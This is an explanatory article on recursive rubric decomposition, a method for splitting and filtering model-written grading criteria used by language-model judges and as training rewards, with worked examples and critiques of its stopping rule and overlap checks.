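# Recursive rubric decomposition: refining the criteria used to judge and train language models by splitting and filtering them

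## What is a rubric, and how does it become a reward?

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) is a method for improving the lists of criteria that language models use to grade one another's answers. Shen, Qiu and colleagues developed it at Meta and describe it in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026). The method starts with a list that a language model has written in one pass, splits the broad criteria into narrower ones, and removes those that are redundant, contradictory or misleading. Developers can use the resulting list to decide which of two answers is better or to supply the reward when they train a model.

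A program can grade some answers without a rubric, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. This doesn't work for a sales email, a short story or most medical advice, where quality has many aspects and competent people disagree about it.

In this field, a rubric is the whole set of criteria for one prompt, and a criterion is one statement that a response either satisfies or does not. The word comes from education, where teachers mark essays against such lists, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Many researchers, including Shen and colleagues, instead call each criterion "a rubric".

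### One overall verdict, or many small ones

A language model used to grade responses is called a judge. In the simplest setup, the judge is given a prompt and a response and asked for a score out of ten, or given two responses and asked which is better. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists the known weaknesses of judges that give one overall verdict. They tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, for its length, or because the same model wrote it, and they do badly on questions they could not have answered themselves. A single score also doesn't show a developer what was wrong with a poor answer.

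Criterion-by-criterion judging replaces one large question with many small ones. The judge sees one response and one criterion and returns a verdict of yes or no. Shen and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore everything outside the criterion, including its own knowledge. A usable criterion therefore has to include the correct answer, as in "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital of Canada."

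With only one response in view, there is no first or second place to favour, an advantage that *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit for building such lists, claims for yes/no questions. (Length can still help. A long response has more chances to mention whatever the criteria happen to list.)

There is some evidence that people, too, agree more when they judge this way. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had three experts rate five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with a list of yes/no questions. They converted both sets of ratings into comparisons between pairs of models and measured the experts' agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was much higher for the questions (0.532) than for the overall scores (0.284). The experts always gave the overall score first, however,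 so part of the gain may come from their having already read the responses.

A judge's verdict on a criterion can still be wrong. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model judges with expert annotators on single criteria. When the experts found a criterion unmet, the judges agreed 89 to 98% of the time. Overall, the judges were stricter than the experts, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. Whether a checklist helps also depends largely on which criteria it includes, and *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that using one sometimes brings no improvement.

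### From verdicts to a score

Shen and colleagues define a criterion as a function $g$ that takes a prompt $P$ and a response $R$ and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. A rubric with $m$ criteria also has $m$ weights, none of them negative, and the score of a response is the weighted sum of its verdicts:

$$f(P,R) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g_k(P,R)$$

The judge prefers whichever of two responses to the same prompt has the higher score. Banning negative weights doesn't limit what a rubric can express, because its writer can always reword a penalty for a fault as a reward for avoiding it. For example, "contains jargon" with a weight of −1 becomes "avoids jargon" with a weight of 1.

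One prompt in their paper asks for an email that sells website speed optimization to owners of online shops. The email should be as short as possible and emphasize the money they could gain. The proposer, the language model that writes the criteria, produced seven criteria on its first attempt, and this example uses four of them. Suppose draft A is a 60-word note to "any business with a website" that promises higher sales and ends by asking for a reply. Draft B is 180 words long, addresses owners of online shops directly and also promises higher sales, but ends without asking for anything.

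| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses owners of e-commerce businesses | 0 | 1 |
| Includes a concrete benefit tied to money | 1 | 1 |
| Has no more than 100 words | 1 | 0 |
| Includes a clear call to action | 1 | 0 |
| Score with every weight set to 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Score with the first weight raised to 3 | 3 | 4 |

With equal weights, draft A scores higher. If the audience criterion counts three times as much as each of the others, draft B scores higher, even though the verdicts are the same. The second criterion doesn't affect which draft wins in either case, because both drafts satisfy it.

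Many systems divide the score by the sum of the weights, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the result is the fraction of criteria satisfied (0.75 for A and 0.5 for B), which *RubricArmor* (October 2026) uses as its reward. The division never changes which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, but it gives a prompt with twenty criteria the same maximum reward as a prompt with five.

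### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes an existing model, scores its own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model in training is the policy. In the version that matters here, one round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several different answers to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues use eight.
2. The judge gives a verdict on every criterion for every answer, and the weighted sum becomes that answer's reward.
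3. The training program computes the average reward of the group and subtracts it from each answer's reward.
4. The program adjusts the policy so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so.

Written out for a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the quantity that drives the update for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

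The best-known algorithm of this kind, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Shen and colleagues use Dr.GRPO, a variant that drops both this division and a correction for answer length because the two together bias training. The researchers also subtract a small penalty when the policy drifts from a reference model.

If four answers get rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.5, so the first answer gets +0.25, the last gets −0.25, and the two in the middle have no effect. If all four had scored 0.75, every $A_i$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt, however good or bad the answers were. Similarly, a criterion that all the answers satisfy raises every reward and the average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels it. A criterion therefore affects training only when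 its verdicts differ between answers.

Errors also do more damage in training than in judging. A judge that misranks a pair of responses makes one mistake, but the same fault in a reward can push the policy further in the wrong direction with each update. For this reason, Shen and colleagues chose reinforcement fine-tuning as a test of their rubrics.

### How checklists became rewards

The yes/no lists were first used for evaluation. In January 2024, InFoBench split 500 instructions into 2,250 questions, which experts wrote and checked by hand. It also showed that a model could answer them. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority answer on 89% of the questions in a sample, for about $19 compared with $1,416 for the experts' time. Chen and colleagues put TICK, from the same year, in the same family, as a method that extracts checkable constraints from the instruction. HealthBench followed in 2025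 with 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such lists of criteria to train a model. Having physicians write them was too expensive, so language models wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. Each criterion's label set its weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional", and 0.9 for avoiding a typical mistake. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, one essential criterion was that the response recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GRPO updated it using the answers' rubric scores as rewards.

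The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained with a plain 1–10 rating as its reward. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating, instead of separate verdicts that were combined in a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to interpret but more brittle. The result therefore supports giving a judge explicit criteria, but it is less informative about adding up separate verdicts, which is what RRD does.

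A second experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. These are the scores on 1,000 held-out conversations, again with a single overall rating as the reward:

| | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 1–10 rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric helped in both columns, and about twice as much when the judge had no reference answer. But a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer did barely better than a reference answer alone. Rubrics written by physicians reached 34.8%, so model-written rubrics were not inherently worse, but they needed good material to start from.

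By 2026 the practice had reached the large laboratories. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of the major Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify. The laboratories document these practices only in part, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reward comes from rubrics, though it is unlikely to be all of it. *GLM-5* (2026), the developers' report, describes combining coded rules, trained reward models that output a score, and generative reward models so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

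### What goes wrong in a one-pass rubric

Most of these systems depend on criteria written by a language model, often in a single step and without revision. Rubrics written this way can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Shen and colleagues identify four defects in these rubrics, and their method addresses each one.

The first is missing coverage. A rubric for the sales email might check the audience, length and call to action but omit money, the one thing the user wanted stressed. This is common, at least with small models. For *C2* (2026), a paper on training models to write better rubrics, annotators examined 80 rubrics by an untuned model with 8 billion parameters, without knowing which model had written each rubric. They found that 17 (21.3%) omitted a key requirement of the prompt. They also checked for irrelevant, vague or conflicting criteria.

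Bundling puts several qualities into one criterion. Shen and colleagues warn their proposer against a criterion that requires a response both to name George Washington as the first U.S. president and to say that he served two terms. A response that names Washington but omits the two terms gets a 0, the same score as a response that gets both wrong.

A criterion can also be inverted, meaning that it tends to favour the worse response. For an email that should be as short as possible, "Explains the service in depth" rewards the draft the user would like less. Because weights cannot be negative, the best weight for an inverted criterion is zero.

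Redundant criteria distort the total score because each one adds its own weight. "Be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" state the same requirement, so a rubric with both counts brevity twice. In the example above, with the audience weighted at 3, draft B led by 4 to 3. Adding a paraphrase of the length criterion with a weight of 1 would tie the drafts, and adding a second would make A win, even though neither draft has changed and nobody has decided that brevity should matter more.

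## How does the loop split a coarse criterion, and when does it stop?

Filtering alone cannot fix missing coverage or bundling, because both leave a rubric without criteria it needs. RRD therefore writes new criteria as well as discarding faulty ones. The judge tests each criterion on answers that other models wrote in advance. If many of these answers satisfy a criterion, it is coarse, meaning that it hardly separates them, and the proposer then writes narrower ones. This cycle of splitting and discarding is the decompose-filter loop.

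### The procedure, step by step

With the settings that Shen and colleagues used, the procedure for one prompt is:

1. Strong models write eight answers, the sampled responses. In the judging experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro write four each.
2. The proposer reads the prompt and the sampled responses and writes an initial rubric.
3. The judge gives a verdict on every criterion for every sampled response, which makes 56 verdicts for a rubric of seven criteria.
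4. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the proposer writes exactly two narrower ones.
5. Filters discard criteria that overlap or conflict with others, or that favour a weaker model's answer over a stronger model's.
6. The remaining criteria go back to step 3, and the loop ends once the number of rejected proposals exceeds 15.

Suppose seven of the eight responses satisfy a criterion. The proposer writes two new criteria; five responses satisfy the first and one satisfies the second. If both criteria pass the filters, the second stays as it is and the first is split again in the next round. After the loop ends, a final stage sets the weights.

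The stopping rule is based on the assumption that rejections indicate the proposer can no longer produce acceptable criteria. Shen and colleagues also intend it to prevent over-decomposition, in which the criteria become so narrow that they measure incidental features of the eight sampled responses, such as a turn of phrase. But the rule counts only rejected proposals, so a proposer that keeps producing new but trivial criteria can continue for a long time before it reaches the limit.

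### What the proposer has to write

For each split, the proposer receives the user's prompt, a set of sampled responses, the coarse criterion and the other criteria in the rubric. In the pseudocode, the set contains only responses that satisfied the coarse criterion, so the proposer looks for differences between responses that have so far received the same verdict.

The instructions state that the criterion is too coarse because several responses have already satisfied it. They ask for two new criteria and don't allow the proposer to reply that the old one was fine. Each new criterion must:

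- check a single thing, with a clear line between pass and fail;
- concern what this user asked for, as opposed to good writing in general;
- separate the responses better than the old criterion did;
- be checkable without an outside search;
- neither repeat a sampled response nor answer the user's question directly.

The new criteria should also keep any critical information from the old one.

Two of these instructions are hard to reconcile. The proposer must not give away the answer, yet each criterion must contain the facts needed to check it, as in the earlier example about Ottawa. Shen and colleagues don't say which instruction takes priority. The two can be read together as allowing a criterion to contain facts that support the answer but not the answer itself, which fits their legal example.

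### Six criteria about evidence become ten

The example comes from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs. A college student accuses his former roommate of stealing his home theatre equipment. The police find that the student never owned any and is prone to making up stories, and the court dismisses the case. The roommate then sues the student for malicious prosecution. The task is to decide whether evidence of the student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible, and why, by choosing one of ten options and writing its letter five times.

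The proposer started with six criteria, and the loop finished with ten. Shen and colleagues publish only the first and last lists, so the matches below are inferred from the wording.

| Initial criterion | Closest final criteria |
|---|---|
| Considers the legal elements of malicious prosecution | Names all four elements: criminal proceedings, an outcome in favour of the person now suing, no probable cause, and malice |
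| Distinguishes general character evidence from reputation evidence that is admissible when character is directly at issue | States the general rule against using character to show how someone acted; states the exception for cases where character is an essential element |
| Addresses whether the reputation serves to show a tendency or as direct evidence of an element | Explains how the reputation bears on probable cause and malice; mentions its bearing on whether the student honestly believed a crime had occurred |
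| Says that admissibility depends on relevance to an element of the claim | Assesses whether the evidence significantly affects a central question in the case |
| Avoids overgeneralizing about such evidence | None |
| Acknowledges that civil and criminal cases may differ | None |

Splitting helps most in the second row, where the initial criterion combined a rule with its exception and a response now gets a separate verdict on each. In the first row, the new criterion is more precise because it requires a response to name the elements, whereas a response could pass the initial one by discussing them in general terms.

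The other four final criteria are less convincing. Two of them, worded almost identically, require the response to weigh the usefulness of the evidence against the prejudice it might cause. Another is about a historical pattern of behaviour that might reveal a motive, and the last is about the legal difference between reputation and character. These would suit a law exam essay better than the multiple-choice question the user asked. A short response could state the exception, choose the option that matches it and still fail most of the final criteria.

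Neither list checks which option the response chose or whether it wrote the letter five times. The ban on answering the question may explain why they don't check the option, but it doesn't explain why they don't check the repetition.

### Why count the responses that pass?

Shen and colleagues reason that distinct responses must differ in some respect, so a criterion that many of them satisfy must miss some of their differences. They compare the loop to a physician's diagnosis. A positive test for inflammation could mean an infection, an autoimmune disease or cancer, so the physician orders narrower tests until only one explanation is left.

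Simple counting shows how well the rule fits this aim. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and a criterion separates a pair when one response passes and the other fails. If $k$ responses pass, the number of separated pairs is

$$k(8-k)$$

| Responses that pass | Pairs separated, out of 28 | What RRD does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Leaves it |
| 1 | 7 | Leaves it |
| 2 | 12 | Leaves it |
| 3 | 15 | Splits it |
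| 4 | 16 | Splits it |
| 5 | 15 | Splits it |
| 6 | 12 | Splits it |
| 7 | 7 | Splits it |
| 8 | 0 | Splits it |

The rule is right to split a criterion that all eight responses satisfy, since that criterion doesn't distinguish between any of them. However, it also splits criteria that three, four or five responses satisfy, which distinguish the most pairs, and it leaves alone a criterion that no response satisfies, which distinguishes none. The rule also fits poorly with the proposer's instructions, which suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria, but after enough splitting the sampled responses fail at least three quarters of the time.

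Shen and colleagues chose the low threshold to keep as few overly broad criteria as possible. This makes sense if the old criterion stays in the rubric. When four of eight responses pass, the six pairs among those four are still tied, and a narrower criterion can separate some of them. If the narrower criteria replace the old one, the rubric may lose a good way to distinguish the four responses that passed from the four that failed.

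Eight responses are also a small sample. Suppose a quarter of all responses would satisfy a criterion, or two in eight. If the responses are independent, more than two will pass in about 32% of samples, so whether the criterion is split depends largely on chance. If half of all responses would satisfy the criterion, it will not be split about 14% of the time.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how well such counts repeat by dividing 48 responses per prompt into groups of eight. Across four datasets, two groups gave the same pass count for 61 to 77% of criteria. Pass rates in two groups had a correlation of at least 0.94 over all criteria, but only about 0.71 over those the researchers classed as uncertain. Eight responses are therefore enough to recognize a criterion that nearly every response passes, but they are much less reliable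 for criteria near a cut-off between two and three passes.

The judge also makes errors. In Yazdani and colleagues' repeated judgments, only 1.3% of single verdicts differed from the majority of three. *RAR^2* (2026), whose training method repeats every verdict to measure its stability, reports that criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is for verdicts and the second for criteria, and the judges were different models. With a single verdict per response, a real difference between responses looks the same as an inconsistent judge, and RRD's splitting rule has no step for telling them apart.

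### Requirements that every good answer meets

A criterion may also have a high pass count because it states a basic requirement that all the sampled responses meet. This is especially likely when strong models write the responses. A criterion that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro always satisfy could still help tell better answers from worse ones when they come from a much smaller model, such as the 4-billion-parameter policy that Shen and colleagues later train.

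*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a method for building rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, requires a comparison with the task before anyone removes a criterion that gives every attempt the same verdict. For example, a user may ask for a new column and want the other sheets left alone. If every competent attempt does so, the criterion doesn't separate the attempts in the sample, but an attempt that damages another sheet should still lose credit. Similarly, according to *psychometrics 101*, a guide to exam statistics, a question that every student answers correctly may be acceptable if it tests mastery but not if it is meant to rank the students.

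In RRD's published rubrics for the prompt "Write me an essay about monkeys", two of the seven initial criteria required an essay with an introduction, body and conclusion, and continuous prose instead of bullet points. The final 33 criteria cover subjects from seed dispersal to monkeys in folklore but include neither requirement, so a bulleted list of facts about monkeys could outscore a good essay.

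Splitting a basic requirement can also force the proposer to invent criteria that have little to do with the question. Another user wrote that there are 10 apples today and that one was eaten yesterday, then asked how many are left. All six initial criteria survived, but the loop added two that reward storytelling. Once the responses all answer 10, they differ little in substance, so a proposer that must produce two new criteria will use less relevant differences.

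Some experimental evidence suggests that pass patterns need this kind of check. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a program choose between possible revisions of criteria for 750 pairs of responses. When it chose only by how well the criteria separated six trial responses and how far two judges agreed, 17.8% of the chosen criteria were invalid for the task. Filtering out invalid revisions first necessarily brought this to zero, and it kept most of the improvement in separation. Accuracy on the pairs rose only from 49.0% to 49.9%, which is too small a difference to establish that the check makes a better judge. The 17.8% is the more useful result, because it shows how easily a criterion can separate responses on grounds unrelated to the task.

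For training, one remedy is to remove a criterion only while it is uninformative. *RAR²* does this with unstable criteria. It leaves them out of the training reward, unless developers protect them because they matter on principle, and restores the full rubric for the final evaluation. RRD could similarly keep a basic requirement in reserve for the rare answer that fails it.

### How far the rubric grows

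On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round and then levelled off. The number of criteria also varied more between prompts as the loop went on. Shen and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a sign that few new dimensions were left to find, and the variation as adaptation to each task's complexity.

The first interpretation is plausible, but the stopping rule would also produce a plateau. Each prompt has a fixed limit on rejections, and the rubric stops growing once it reaches that limit, even if it still lacks something important.

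The published examples don't fit the second interpretation very well:

| Prompt | Initial criteria | Final criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Apples left today | 6 | 8 |
| Evidence in a malicious prosecution case | 6 | 10 |
| Greek influence on science | 7 | 26 |
| Short sales email | 7 | 30 |
| Lucrative skill to learn in six months | 6 | 31 |
| Essay about monkeys | 7 | 33 |

The legal question is harder than the essay about monkeys but ends with less than a third as many criteria. In these examples, the number of criteria seems to depend on how many different things a response could mention. That works poorly for the sales email, which the user wanted as short as possible. The email's final rubric rewards, among other things, an analogy, a case study, statistics, a free audit and a description of the technical methods, and a vague criterion about concise language has replaced the initial limit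 of 100 words.

### What the published description leaves open

Shen and colleagues had not released code when Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced their method in *Support Vector Rubrics*. The reproduction therefore had to rely on the original paper, whose text and pseudocode disagree on several points.

In the paper's text, the loop splits a criterion when more than two responses satisfy it. In the pseudocode, the threshold is at least $n$ responses, so with $n = 2$ the loop would also split a criterion that exactly two satisfy. The pseudocode also uses $n$ for the number of sampled responses, so a programmer who followed it literally with eight responses would split only the criteria that all eight satisfy.

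The pseudocode also omits the comparison with a weaker model. It sets the count of rejected criteria to zero and never increases it, so the loop as written would not end. In the main text, the count accumulates over the whole loop, but an appendix describes stopping when a single round produces too many rejections.

Sun and colleagues split a criterion when more than two responses passed it, asked for two new criteria each time and set the rejection limit at 15. They also added a maximum depth of three splits, which the original paper does not mention. On 1,147 prompts from another benchmark, with a different proposer, they made 13,981 splitting calls, or about 12 per prompt. These calls produced roughly 24 proposed criteria per prompt on top of the initial ones, but the final rubrics had a mean of 10.4 criteria and a median of 8. Because the prompts, the models and the depth limit all differed,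 the difference from Shen and colleagues' 20 criteria can't be attributed to any one of them.

The most important thing left unclear is whether the old criterion stays on the list after a split. The pseudocode adds the two new criteria without removing their parent. The overlap filter then removes any criterion that overlaps with another, and its instructions count a narrower version of the same requirement as an overlap. Taken literally, this could remove both parent and child. The published list for the apples keeps all six original criteria, but the one for the legal question keeps none in its original wording, so the lists don't settle the matter. Qian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their own method, where the new criteria must together cover the parent and only criteria that haven't been split count towards the score.

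Whether the parent criterion is kept changes what a rubric rewards. Suppose one response to the legal question discusses the elements of malicious prosecution in general terms, a second names all four, and a third omits them. If the parent stays alongside the narrower criterion, the responses score 1, 2 and 0 on this point. If only the narrower criterion remains, they score 0, 1 and 0, so the first gets no more credit than the third.

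## How are overlapping and conflicting criteria removed, and what slips through?

Before RRD keeps a new criterion, it asks a language model whether the criterion overlaps with any existing one and, separately, whether it contradicts any. If either answer is yes, RRD rejects the criterion, and the rejection counts towards the limit of 15 that ends the loop.

### The two checks

Shen and colleagues tell the model to report an overlap in any of these cases:

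- The new criterion has the same intent as an existing one.
- It is a strict subset or superset of an existing one, meaning that it makes the same demand more narrowly or more broadly.
- An existing criterion covers at least 70% of its meaning, so that using both would hardly change the scores.

The model has to compare meanings and ignore wording, so adding a qualifier such as "clearly" doesn't make a criterion new.

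A new criterion conflicts with an existing one if it reverses that criterion, for example by forbidding what it requires. Two criteria don't conflict merely because they set different thresholds or concern different qualities.

| Existing criterion | New criterion | Overlap? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | Avoid unnecessary verbosity | Yes | No |
| Be clear | Be concise | No | No |
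| Maximize brevity | Maximize elaboration | No | Yes |
| At most 150 words | At most 120 words | Yes | No |

These pairs come from the two prompts. Where a prompt doesn't include an answer for a pair, the answer follows from the prompt's definitions. The two word limits don't conflict, but RRD still rejects the new one because any response that meets the 120-word limit also meets the 150-word limit.

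The model receives only the existing criteria and the new one, not the user's prompt, the sampled responses or any verdicts, so it can only estimate whether using both criteria would change the scores. Shen and colleagues also don't explain how to measure 70% of a meaning, so the figure is a rough guide to strictness.

The missing prompt matters most when criteria conflict. For example, the rubric for a short email might already contain "Explains the service in depth" when the proposer writes "Keeps the email brief". RRD rejects the new criterion because it came second, although only the new one matches the user's request. The one-word answer doesn't identify which existing criterion conflicts with the new one, so the program cannot keep the better of the two.

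Sun and colleagues' method ranks criteria by relevance and drops those that nearly duplicate a higher-ranked one. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) adapts recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) to comparisons between two pieces of code. It keeps RRD's overlap and conflict checks, but when two narrower criteria favour different pieces of code, it keeps both verdicts and lets a final judge weigh the trade-off.

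### Why splitting collides with the overlap check

Splitting is meant to produce narrower versions of a criterion, but they count as overlaps under RRD's definition. For example, the criterion that requires all four elements of malicious prosecution is a subset of the more general criterion it was split from.

Splitting a bundled criterion causes the same problem in the other direction. Any response that satisfies the bundled criterion about George Washington also satisfies each half, so each half is broader than the original. The definition of overlap includes broader versions, so both halves count as overlapping with the original.

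Splitting a bundled criterion produces parts that responses pass at least as often as the original. If five of eight responses satisfy both halves together, at least five satisfy each half alone. The loop splits criteria that many responses pass, so it will split the halves again. Bundling makes a criterion harder to pass, so a high pass count is a poor sign of it.

The simplest solution would be to leave the parent out of the comparison. The proposer's instructions suggest this, because they list the criterion to improve separately from the criteria the new ones must not overlap. The overlap prompt doesn't make this distinction, and Shen and colleagues don't say whether its list includes the parent. If it did, a model that applied the definition exactly would reject almost every proper split. The rubrics do grow, so either the parent is left out or the model applies the definition loosely.

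### Similar meanings and similar verdicts

Both checks compare meanings, but a response's score depends on verdicts. Suppose four drafts of the sales email have 90, 110, 130 and 200 words, and only the second and fourth cite evidence:

| Criterion | 90 words | 110 words | 130 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a well-known company or study | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a figure for sales lost to slow pages | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
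| Has no more than 120 words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no more than 150 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two criteria about evidence have different requirements, and an email could meet either one alone, so the overlap check would probably keep both. But a writer who cites a study is likely to quote a figure from it, so the two verdicts agree on every draft and evidence counts twice in the score.

The word limits are much closer in meaning, but the 130-word draft meets one and fails the other. Keeping both gives that draft partial credit for being nearly short enough. RRD would reject one of the limits, which would remove the partial credit.

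Criteria with similar wording are more likely to count the same thing twice, but many similarly worded pairs don't. Yazdani and colleagues searched real data for pairs of criteria whose verdicts still moved together after allowing for the overall quality of the responses. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share whose verdicts moved together in this way was only 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the level expected by chance.

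Criteria with different meanings can be strongly correlated. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria designed to measure distinct qualities. Across 210 attempts, even the least related pair, factual correctness and presentation, had a correlation of 0.45. Each of the five still made its own contribution to the decision to accept or reject the work, so correlation alone is not a good reason to delete a criterion. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found that expert rubrics also contain criteria whose verdicts are correlated. RRD handles the remaining correlation in its final stage by giving groups of similar criteria less weight.

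### What the published rubrics keep

Shen and colleagues publish initial and final rubrics for six prompts, which they selected to illustrate finer detail and wider coverage. These examples show what kinds of fault can get through the filters, but they can't establish how often the filters fail.

For the sales email, three of the seven initial criteria could count against a longer draft: the 100-word limit and the bans on irrelevant technical details and generic claims. Only one of the 30 final criteria, the one about concise language, could do the same. The other 29 each reward the email for an additional feature, and most of these features take extra words.

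Two of the 29 criteria reward almost the same statement, that a faster website ranks higher in search results and so brings in more sales. With equal weights, one sentence could satisfy both and add two points. Even if that sentence made the email fail the criterion about concise language, the email would lose only one point, so it would still score higher than it would without the sentence.

None of these criteria contradicts "be concise" under RRD's definition, because including a case study and being brief are different qualities. The problem is the combined length of everything the rubric rewards. A model that looks for opposites one pair at a time will miss it, especially when it doesn't know that the user asked for a short email.

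The rubric's treatment of technical detail also changes. An initial criterion rewarded emails that avoid technical jargon and details unrelated to the benefits, while a final one rewards naming methods such as caching and image optimization. The conflict check might have caught this, but the initial criterion is missing from the final list. If the loop removed it before checking the new one, there was no conflict left to detect.

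One user asked how Greek thought influenced the development of science. An initial criterion warned against crediting the Greeks with modern concepts such as peer review and experimental control. A final criterion rewards a response for explaining how Greek methods of debate shaped modern peer review. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since the Greeks could have influenced peer review without practising it. But a response that follows the warning by leaving out peer review loses a point. The caution about experiments was better preserved, because another final criterion includes the point that the Greeks did not fully practise experimentation.

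**The essay on monkeys.** The 33 final criteria contain several near-duplicates:

| Subject | Criterion | Near-duplicate or narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | The role of monkeys in ecological balance and biodiversity, through their interactions with other species | Their role in promoting biodiversity, through their interactions with other species |
| Ethics | Human responsibilities towards monkeys, including in research and conservation | The ethics of research on monkeys; the ethics of conserving their habitats |
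| Art | How monkeys inspire visual art, music and dance | How monkeys influence visual art, music and dance |

By RRD's definition, the paired criteria on ecology and art have the same intent, and the two narrower criteria on ethics are subsets of the general one. The filter should have rejected these overlaps, but it missed them, so a single paragraph about the ethics of experiments and habitat conservation can earn three points. The check may become less reliable as a rubric grows, because the model must compare one criterion with dozens of others and reply with a single word.

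Two of the six initial criteria for the apple puzzle require nearly the same explanation, that the apple eaten yesterday doesn't affect today's count. The overlap prompt only compares new criteria with existing ones, so duplicates within the initial rubric can survive. The two storytelling criteria that the loop added also overlap, because the second only adds that the story must keep the number at 10. A correct answer with a one-sentence explanation can meet all six initial criteria but score only 6 out of 8, while a short story about the apples can score 8.

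Neither check tests whether a judge could apply a criterion. For the user who wanted to learn a profitable skill in six months, 20 of the 31 final criteria begin with "evaluates", "assesses" or "examines". Many describe a task for a grader, such as assessing the degree to which a response includes practical examples, so the judge must answer yes or no without knowing what degree is enough.

### Over-splitting and its two safeguards

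In over-decomposition, criteria track accidental features of the sampled responses. Shen and colleagues guard against this with a limit on rejections and with overlap and conflict checks, which are meant to keep repeated criteria from accumulating.

Neither check tests directly for accidental features. One criterion on the Greek science list rewards a response for presenting Greek thought as the beginning of a "cathedral of knowledge". The quotation marks suggest that the proposer took the metaphor from one of the sampled responses. The criterion passes both checks because it is new and doesn't contradict any other criterion.

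The overlap check may encourage minor criteria. Once a rubric covers the main points, a new proposal about any of them counts as an overlap, so the proposals most likely to pass are about minor points.

Shen and colleagues tested different rejection limits on JudgeBench, and the results offer some evidence that a longer search can reduce accuracy. When they raised the limit from 15 rejections to 20, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%. Accuracy with whitened-uniform weights, which correct for correlated criteria, barely changed (73.3% and 73.1%). This would fit a build-up of overlapping criteria. However, the 3.7-point drop is only 13 of 350 response pairs, and accuracy with equal weights also fell when the limit went from 5 to 10, so some of the change may be chance.

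More careful instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem. RRD already instructs its proposer to avoid overlap and generic advice. In an experiment that did not examine overlap, Qian and colleagues told a model to write criteria that were valid, separated good responses from bad ones and led different judges to the same verdict. Adding these instructions raised the variance of scores between responses only from 0.511 to 0.521 and lowered the variance between judges only from 0.275 to 0.273.

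Testing the rubric on a deliberately bad response is more promising. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write poor responses whose faults the current rubric may overlook. A separate model, which sees only the task and one of these responses, lists the response's defects. Any relevant defect that the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. For the sales email, the reviewing model would see the request for brevity and could object to a draft that is too long.

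### Faults in other generated rubrics

RRD's examples fit into a broader list of faults. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, developed the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT) from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and others by models. It has nine categories:

- subjective wording;
- factual claims that a grader has no means of checking;
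- bundled requirements;
- missing criteria;
- unnecessarily strict requirements;
- redundancy;
- criteria that measure the wrong objective;
- criteria that a response can satisfy by superficial means;
- weights that don't reflect importance.

RRD has no separate check for subjective wording or for superficial ways to score well. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, calls a rubric "hackable" if a response can score highly by inflating a proxy without serving the user better. The final rubric for the sales email is close to hackable, because adding selling points raises the score even though the user wanted fewer words.

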